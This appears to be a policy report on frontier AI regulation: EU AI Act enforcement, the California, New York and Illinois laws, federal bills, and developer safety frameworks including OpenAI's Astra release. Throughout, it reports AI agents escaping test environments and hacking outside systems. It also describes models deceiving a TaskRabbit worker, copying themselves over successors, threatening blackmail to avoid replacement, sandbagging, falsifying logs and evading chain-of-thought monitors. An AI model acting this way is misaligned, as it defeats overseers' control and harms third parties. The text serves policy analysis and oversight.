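The Commission gained power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has few staff for this work. The drafters had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act, but the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In October the office employed about 125 people in total (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

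The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. The other, sent to developers of the most advanced models, concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

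In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the AI Office sent both companies more questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

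Virkkunen explained why the second round was necessary. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported her saying that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A reporting duty is of limited use in such cases, because companies can only report what they know.

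The companies have not reported everything they did know, either. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI filed no report on a May 2026 incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems. However, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI did file. Hennis writes for a firm that sells compliance training, but the doubt is serious because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing at all.

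Both companies replied to the Commission on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, unnamed sources say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

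### Whether the Act covers testing

The AI Act mainly regulates products. It refers throughout to "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and it has exemptions for research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules don't cover research, testing or development. This uncertainty matters more for evasion of oversight than for misuse, because most misuse can happen only after a model is released.

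The Commission says the Act applies, but its officials have described its reach differently. It told Soares that the duties, including those on loss of control, apply from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU market. He seems to have included cyberattacks and chemical or biological misuse under loss of control, though Appendix 1.4 keeps them separate from it. Another official, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

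The difference between these positions could decide a case. If the duties run from the start of training, a company breaks the law when it fails to assess the risk of an escape, even if the model never escapes. If they begin only when the model escapes, the company had no duty to prevent the escape, only to deal with the consequences. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may take the first view and treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Recital 110 somewhat supports this view, since it says that systemic risks can arise along a model's entire lifecycle.

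The code offers only limited help with models still in testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to assess and reduce risks during development as well as after release, and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping such promises. But the code is a means of complying with the Act, so if a court found that the Act doesn't cover a model in testing, it is hard to see how the Commission could fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise about one.

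Even a clear answer would not settle who pays for the damage. The EU has shelved separate rules on AI liability. Gori pointed out that under the EU's general product liability directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. An AI developer whose agent broke out of a test could make the same argument. Gori asked whether that argument should be enough, or whether the authorities should look at what the developer did to prevent the escape.

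## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws share one template. That template is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks and report certain incidents, but the law sets no safety standard that models must meet.

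SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law's opening findings (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) attribute catastrophic risks to "both malicious uses and malfunctions", with loss of control among the examples. This is close to the Bletchley Declaration's distinction, but the definitions that create the duties divide the risks differently.

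### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The incident must either kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause property losses above $1 billion. The model must also do one of three things:

- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
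- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53 makes the size of the harm a condition for all three alternatives, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists it as if it were a fourth. An agent that escapes therefore counts as a catastrophic risk only if its developer could foresee it causing enormous harm. Neither hospital break-in comes close to the threshold.

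The weapons clause covers misuse, because it concerns a model assisting someone. It is wider than the weapons paragraph of the Seoul statement, which left out nuclear weapons and state actors. The evasion clause covers evasion of oversight. Read literally, it could also cover the unusual case of a model that escapes its developer's control on a user's orders.

SB 53's clause on unsupervised crime covers both risks because it depends on whether a person was supervising the model, not on who had the idea for the crime. By contrast, the federal agencies' voluntary definition of a control incident depends on whether anyone instructed the agent. The SB 53 clause includes murder and theft, which usually require intent, but the law gives no guidance on how to decide what a model intended.

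### Four worked examples

Suppose a frontier model takes part in a cyberattack on an electricity company. The attack destroys equipment and data worth $1.2 billion and injures nobody. All of the loss is property damage rather than a fall in the company's share price, which SB 53 does not count.

In the supervised attack, a criminal directs the model, reads everything it produces and approves each step. The weapons clause does not apply because the attack involves no weapon of the listed kinds. The clause on unsupervised crime does not apply either, because a human supervises throughout, and the statute does not require the supervisor to be well-meaning. The evasion clause also seems not to apply, because the model does what its user wants. If the model was jailbroken, it is more natural to say that the criminal evaded the developer's control than that the model did, though one could argue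 the latter. The supervised attack therefore probably falls outside the definition, even though it causes well over $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 covers expert help with a nerve agent but not with a cyberattack, whereas the EU's code covers both. The analysis that legislators received before the final vote, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), partly explains the difference. The law was meant to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what earlier technology already posed, and skilled criminals could already attack companies with ordinary software. But the same analysis warns that AI lowers the technical barriers for attackers, and AI does so whether or not the attacker watches each step.

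Suppose the same criminal names the target but takes no further part, and the model carries out the attack alone. The clause on unsupervised crime covers this attack, although it is plainly misuse. A defence lawyer might argue that the order itself was a human "intervention". The clause would then cover only crimes that nobody had ordered, but the committee wrote of models operating with "minimal or no human prompting", so it evidently expected some prompting.

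An attack is hard to classify when a criminal orders it but supervises only part of it. If the criminal approves five of the model's four thousand actions, it is unclear whether the attack had "meaningful" human oversight, because SB 53 does not define the word. This may matter less for risk assessment than for reporting. A developer cannot know how closely future criminals will supervise its model, so a sensible assessment would include both supervised and unsupervised attacks.

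An engineer at the electricity company asks the model for a list of outdated software, and the model attacks the network without anyone suggesting it. The clause on unsupervised crime covers this too. The evasion clause also applies if the model broke through a restriction on the way. Evasion is harder to establish if the engineer had carelessly given the model access to everything, but only one of the clauses has to apply.

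**The deceptive model.** A model used internally by its developer falsifies its activity logs to hide from the monitoring team that it is using more computers than it should. It causes no damage. Only the evasion clause could apply, and only if the developer could foresee such behavior leading to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Reasonable engineers could disagree about that. SB 53's incident rules address the deception more directly.

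### Critical safety incidents

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
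- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

The attack a person ordered and the attack the model carried out without instructions are both reportable as catastrophic risks that materialised, but the attack carried out under supervision doesn't seem to be reportable at all. The provision on weights does not specify who takes them, so it covers both a thief and a model that copies itself.

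SB 53 does not define "loss of control". Developers must report it if it injures even one person, but not if it only damages property. If a model got out of control and destroyed $900 million of equipment without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it as loss of control, and the damage would be too small to count as a catastrophic risk. According to the committee, late amendments had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm.

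The deception provision in SB 53 survived without any requirement of harm. It is the closest the law comes to a duty to report a propensity, because it concerns how the model has behaved and what this suggests about its future behaviour. It covers only deception of the developer, so it does not apply when the economist's agent tells her, a user, that its figures came from public pages, or when a model openly switches off a monitor. But the wording does not require the model to act unprompted, so the duty might also apply when a criminal orders an agent to disguise its work from the developer's monitoring.

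An evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" is also exempt. Researchers often try to make models deceive people, and the committee's analysis describes several of the results. During testing, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision so that a worker on the TaskRabbit website would solve a puzzle meant to block bots. In another experiment, a model due for replacement copied itself over its successor. A Claude model, told that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, indicated that it would blackmail him. Without the exemption, developers would have to file a report whenever a test elicited the behavior, which would give them a reason to test less.

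The exception is sensible, but its limits are unclear. "This behavior" seems to mean deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. The exception presumably doesn't apply if a model does that during a test of its hacking skill, because the test was designed to elicit hacking. This affects whether the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents was reportable.

The developer makes the first judgement about whether a deception demonstrates materially increased risk, and it has an interest in the answer. If the deceptive model's developer decided the falsified logs were a minor fault, outsiders would have little chance of finding out, although members of the public may report incidents too. The best check is probably SB 53's whistleblower protection, which covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state's attorney general if they have reasonable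 cause to believe that the company has broken the law.

Large developers that fail to report face a penalty of at most $1 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty does not apply to them.

### Safety frameworks and internal use

Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". As with the tiers in the EU's code, none of the thresholds has to depend on propensity. The committee told legislators that the frameworks would explain whether risks "arise from misuse or model evasion", but the enacted text doesn't require this. A company can therefore comply with the law using thresholds that don't distinguish between the two.

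The requirements on internal use address evasion more explicitly. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. The office keeps the summaries confidential.

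The summaries exist because SB 53's public reports on individual models cover only released ones, and the committee thought the most serious risks might emerge well before release. It quoted experts whom Newsom had asked to study frontier model regulation. They warned that capable systems might learn to deceive people and evade oversight, a risk they considered unique to AI.

California has largely avoided the European argument about whether the law covers models in testing, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so it arguably doesn't cover a model that hasn't yet reached that total in training, even if the model has already tried to escape.

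SB 53 requires companies to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, but it sets no minimum for what an assessment must contain. A company has to carry out the assessments it promises in its framework, but if it promises little, it can send the state very little.

### Arguments over the control clauses

California's fiercest dispute about control was over an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics called this "kill switch" technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. SB 53 dropped the requirement and keeps evasion as a category of risk, but lets each developer choose its own safeguards.

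The committee gave two reasons for including evasion in SB 53. The first was that conduct involving weapons, cyberattacks or evasion would once have required expert knowledge. This is a good argument about weapons and cyberattacks, but it hardly fits evasion, which was never something human experts did. The second, more convincing reason is that models working with little or no prompting can evade control in ways that earlier technology could not.

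The committee's evidence came mostly from the laboratory tests and an older story from Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. He had trained a system to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles collecting points, repeatedly catching fire, instead of finishing the race. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about the danger of "rogue or deceptive AI", partly because evidence was so scarce. That was a fair description in September 2025, but the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 have made the evasion clause look much less speculative.

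Anthropic supported SB 53, saying that it would formalise what leading developers already did. It also argued that competition might push companies to cut back their safety programmes without the law. Both arguments apply equally to misuse and evasion.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. In the passages the committee quotes, they objected to several duties that make the evasion clause effective, but not to the clause itself. They called quarterly summaries of internal risk unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them. They also said a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million penalty was too high for a paperwork error.

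The complaint about the deadline has some merit for evasion, because working out what a deceptive model has done can take weeks. But the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, and the developer can amend its report later. The trade groups also wanted developers to have no obligations for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. This seems reasonable for evasion in particular, because if a stranger retrains an open model and the new version escapes, the original developer may never have had a chance to test it.

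### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. One sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, argued for it by citing both misuse and loss of control. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, his office warned of AI "in the wrong hands" and quoted the *International AI Safety Report* on "society losing control".

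The bill itself seems to have been narrower. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* says the bill's "critical harm" includes harm from weapons and from crimes that a model commits autonomously, and doesn't mention evasion. But the bill went further than California's by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul and Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, agreed on a compromise that took much of its wording from California's law. The amended Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) has the same three clauses on what the model does and the same four kinds of incident as California's, and it no longer bans the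 release of risky models. If TechRepublic's description is complete, evasion entered New York's definition of severe harm because the governor preferred California's law.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. The enacted text repeats the three clauses and four kinds of incident almost word for word (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said the aim was to have safeguards before "a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Pritzker told reporters that Congress should be passing similar legislation (Daily Herald).

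All three states therefore give the same answers to the four worked examples, including the probable omission of the supervised attack. The differences lie in the duties:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
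| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or as agreed with the state | Every three months, or as agreed with the state |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The 72-hour reporting period in New York and Illinois can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which leaves less time to investigate a deceptive model before reporting. New York also controls the schedule for internal summaries, so a company can't decide on its own that once a year is enough.

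New York's legislators left out California's finding about malicious uses and malfunctions, so their Act mentions catastrophic risks but not their sources. They added a provision that lets a large developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. The developer would most obviously blame the criminal for the ordered attack. It would have more trouble finding someone else to blame for the uninstructed attack, although it might point to the engineer who gave the model too much access.

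Illinois's main addition is an audit. The statute describes an audit of whether the company complies with the law's requirements, including its duty to follow its own framework, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a safety audit of frontier models. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls. This could reveal that a company never carried out the checks it promised on models circumventing oversight, but not necessarily that the checks were too weak to catch a deceptive model.

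### Proposals in Congress

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". The bill lists loss of control and "weaponization" by adversaries of the United States as separate kinds of incident, along with threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", which means deceiving designers or operators. Attempts also count as incidents, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

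The federal bill gives loss of control seven alternative meanings, including subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms, pursuing unintended goals, and deviating from "rules established by human designers or operators". The last is broad enough that it could cover a chatbot that swears when its developer has told it not to. It could also cover the supervised attack, which probably isn't a catastrophic risk under California's law. Developers train their models to refuse to help with cyberattacks, so a model that helps a criminal carry one out has deviated from its designers' rules.

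The deceptive model would count as scheming, whether or not its behaviour suggested a risk of catastrophe. The bill has no exception for tests designed to elicit deception, which makes sense because the programme would run such tests itself. The programme would also have to match the jailbreaking techniques that sophisticated attackers might use, so it would test for both evasion of oversight and deliberate misuse.

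Developers could not release a model unless they took part in the programme and handed over requested materials, potentially including the model's weights. The fine for disobeying would be at least $1 million a day. The programme could not order a developer to make a model safer, but Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the compulsory disclosures and fines. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from the tracker PolicySoup, lists the bill as still in committee.

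A newer House bill, from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would fill some of the gaps in the states' reporting rules. According to PYMNTS, developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also cover serious near misses in which luck rather than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm. The state laws require developers to report a near miss only if it involves a particular kind of deception.

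The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would override state requirements on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, and its sponsor's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws it would displace, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The main risk the essay identifies is that a court might strike down the federal transparency duties but leave the ban on state ones in place. Developers would then have no federal or state duty to disclose how they manage misuse or evasion.

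## The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In a safety framework, an AI developer lists the severe risks it tests for, the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, and what it will do when a model reaches one. Laws in Europe and in American states now rely on these documents but let the companies set most of the thresholds. OpenAI's main framework has no separate threshold for evasion of oversight and deals with it partly through its hacking threshold. Google DeepMind's framework has levels for misuse and exploratory levels for misalignment. Anthropic's 2025 policy had thresholds for dangerous capabilities but none for evasion of oversight.

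### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research), and sets two thresholds for each. A model at "High" could significantly increase an existing danger, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at "Critical" could create an unprecedented danger, so it needs safeguards during development too. The framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

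The thresholds describe what a model could help someone do or could do on its own, so they don't depend on who starts the harm. Both hospital break-ins would count towards the same cyber threshold if they required enough hacking skill. But the tests are better suited to misuse. OpenAI tries to measure everything a determined attacker could get out of a model, using a version that almost never refuses and the best available tools. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a similar aim among the features company policies share. A test like this could show that the economist's agent could break into the hospital's server, but not whether it would do so to complete a table.

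OpenAI distinguishes between a malicious user and a misaligned model when it chooses safeguards. The requirements at High vary by capability:

| Capability at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external release | For large-scale internal use |
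| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment during internal use. The reason is that a model that hacks well and works autonomously might get past the sandboxes and monitoring around it, and OpenAI could then lose its means of tracking every other risk. This reasoning applies at least partly to AI self-improvement, since a model that does much of a company's research could sabotage safety tests without hacking anything. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, welcomed the new attention to misalignment during internal use but objected to limiting the safeguards to the cyber category.

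The framework has a partial remedy. If a model can carry out something like a major cyberattack over many steps without human direction, OpenAI may require a report on misalignment safeguards, regardless of which capability has reached High. But the framework lists this only as a "potential response" under "Research Categories", which are dangers that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds.

OpenAI's list includes most of what the Seoul ministers called evasion of oversight. "Undermining Safeguards" covers a model deceiving people, colluding with the AI models that supervise it and planting weaknesses in safety code. Sandbagging has its own entry. OpenAI defines both by "ability and propensity", whereas the ministers wrote "or". The entry on autonomous replication covers a model that survives, copies itself and resists shutdown, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative".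 It therefore includes cases where a criminal orders an agent to copy itself, which the Seoul wording on replication left out.

OpenAI used to track "Model Autonomy" as a separate category. In April 2025 it kept self-improvement as a tracked capability but moved long-range autonomy and replication to its research categories, because it thought the ways they might cause severe harm were not yet understood well enough. Tracked capabilities must be measurable, among other criteria. This is a reasonable rule for setting thresholds, but it means that OpenAI's commitments are weakest for the risks that are hardest to measure.

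OpenAI's safeguards are more balanced between the two risks. It guards against malicious users with refusals that withstand jailbreaks, monitoring that catches people who get past them, and access limited to trusted users. To address misalignment, it might show that the model cannot act autonomously, applies human values in new situations, follows instructions reliably, works under effective oversight, or lacks the permissions it would need to do harm. Vetting users would not have stopped the economist's agent, because the economist would have passed the vetting.

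OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It would first have to conclude that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. This makes some sense for misuse, since a criminal whom OpenAI refuses could use the other model. It makes much less sense for evasion, because an escaped OpenAI agent would do just as much damage even if another company's agent might escape too.

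### OpenAI's framework for California and Europe

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's law and the European code. It uses the code's four risks, so loss of control has its own tiers, separate from cyber offence. It did not replace the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

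OpenAI's new framework defines loss of control by combining the European code's wording with what are evidently two clauses of California's law, one on evading control and one on autonomous crime. The clause on autonomous crime can cover a crime that a person ordered but did not supervise, so OpenAI has classed some misuse as loss of control, perhaps unintentionally.

The three tiers for loss of control depend on how well a model can work alone and hide what it is doing:

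- At Tier 1, a model handles complex tasks but falls short of human experts. It deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to.
- At Tier 2, it is broadly as capable as an expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts).
- At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading control.

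All three tiers are levels of capability. One example for Tier 2 is a model that exploits gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so", which leaves open whether it would do so without the incentive. The economist's agent might show a worrying propensity and still be at Tier 1. Apart from the risks of self-improvement, OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

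OpenAI's framework applies to models it has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, which is close to what California requires.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind separates the two risks most clearly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the frameworks in force in late 2025. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September of that year, has misuse levels in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Machine learning research and misalignment are separate areas, and the company calls the misalignment one exploratory. It calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", so they too are based on what a model can do.

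This arrangement prevents anyone from presenting a thorough test of misuse as a test of misalignment. One disadvantage is that it counts hacking skill as a misuse risk, although that skill also helps an agent escape. Google DeepMind's testers would therefore have to consider a high cyber score when they assess misalignment, even if no user seems likely to abuse the model.

Putting manipulation under misuse suits a political campaign that uses a model to sway voters, but not a model that manipulates its own overseers.

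According to the Future of Life Institute, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, named two main risks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous AI research. The company was still evaluating cyber operations as an emerging risk, and it left out persuasion as "not yet sufficiently understood". Evasion of oversight was not on the list. The closest entry was autonomous AI research, because a model that could do it would have many chances to interfere with its own supervision, but the threshold for that entry measures research skill.

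Anthropic's safeguards in that version also mainly addressed threats from people. Anthropic mapped how an adversary might misuse a released model and how a thief might steal its weights, but this does little to stop an agent from misbehaving on the company's own servers. Anthropic replaced that version with version 3.0 in February 2026.

xAI takes a simpler approach, with just two headings, malicious use and loss of control. Under these it looks at three things: how easily people can abuse the model, for example by jailbreaking it, whether it has worrying propensities such as deceiving its user, and dual-use capabilities such as hacking. This is probably the neatest fit with the terms in the Bletchley Declaration, and it gives propensity a place that the other frameworks mostly don't. The thresholds are less even. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI puts numbers on catastrophic malicious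 use, in expected deaths and economic damage, and mentions no equivalent for loss of control.

The comparison also includes three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, but the institute found no published framework from any of them. Z.ai had promised one when it signed the Seoul commitments under the name Zhipu.ai.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

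The evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release two days later. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, it broke out of the browser's sandbox on a build that turned out to lack some protections. It took another 12 hours to break out of the sandbox in the official release. On the operating system, it found a way to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

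Irregular, an outside security lab, tested Astra on 226 challenges that involved attacking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of tests gave somewhat different results for attacks on well-defended systems, and OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

OpenAI considered separately who would start an attack, which none of this evidence covers. It planned for two routes to severe harm: a malicious person using Astra, and Astra taking actions that nobody authorised.

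To limit misuse by users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Automated filters (classifiers) screen for abuse during use, and OpenAI also looks for offenders afterwards.

OpenAI's other main restriction is on access. The standard version won't write even a demonstration exploit, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

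**Measures against the model.** OpenAI trained Astra to respect security restrictions and stay within the scope of its task, then tested whether it did. In one test, which resembles the economist's case, an automated reviewer blocks an action the model attempts. The model can then stop, look for a safer way, try much the same thing again, or exploit a weakness to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer.

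The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face led to another test. OpenAI gave models its hardest hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and left surrounding systems open as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Astra's result is impressive, but the test closely resembles an incident that OpenAI had just spent weeks trying not to repeat. Six days after the release, the company added a caution to the system card that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. It also pointed to evidence that the model can recognise evaluations.

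Because training might fail, a monitoring system checks Astra's chain of thought and actions while Astra works, and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the system covers all external use in which Astra has access to tools.

For Astra's use inside the company, OpenAI added stricter isolation, encrypted the model's saved copies, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. The encryption protects against theft and against the model possibly copying itself. Monitoring alerts staff who can stop a task.

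OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. If so, the company already had the means to prevent it but had not applied them during testing.

If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. When a company connects Astra to its own software, the task simply stops. A user review would work well for the economist, who could stop her agent when she saw it was about to break into a hospital. But the criminal would approve the action, so OpenAI still needs the refusals and misuse filters.

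Some measures, such as defences against prompt injection, don't fit clearly under either evasion of oversight or deliberate misuse. In prompt injection, an outsider attacks an agent whose user may be honest. OpenAI trained the model to resist these attacks and reports that, in internal tests with instructions hidden in outside content, the defence succeeded 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%.

**Monitoring is getting harder.** Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. In tests, it could underperform without being noticed when told to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage. These results measure capability, since the testers asked for the behaviour. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is less inclined to break rules than its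 predecessor.

Even so, the results are uncomfortably close to Tier 2 for loss of control in the company's other framework, which describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. The results show evasion only some of the time, but a small improvement might be enough to reach Tier 2.

Both sets of safeguards have drawbacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI accepted that the limits on cyber work would stop some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses in their own systems. The misalignment monitor may interrupt long tasks that have nothing to do with hacking, and it uses a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

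### Whether OpenAI has replaced its framework

Astra reached the Critical level, for which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no finished rules. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI seems to have done neither quite as the text suggests. It paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was at Critical. OpenAI maintains that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's condition for release. But a list of measures for one model does not set a standard that the next model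 could fail, though OpenAI may have such a standard internally.

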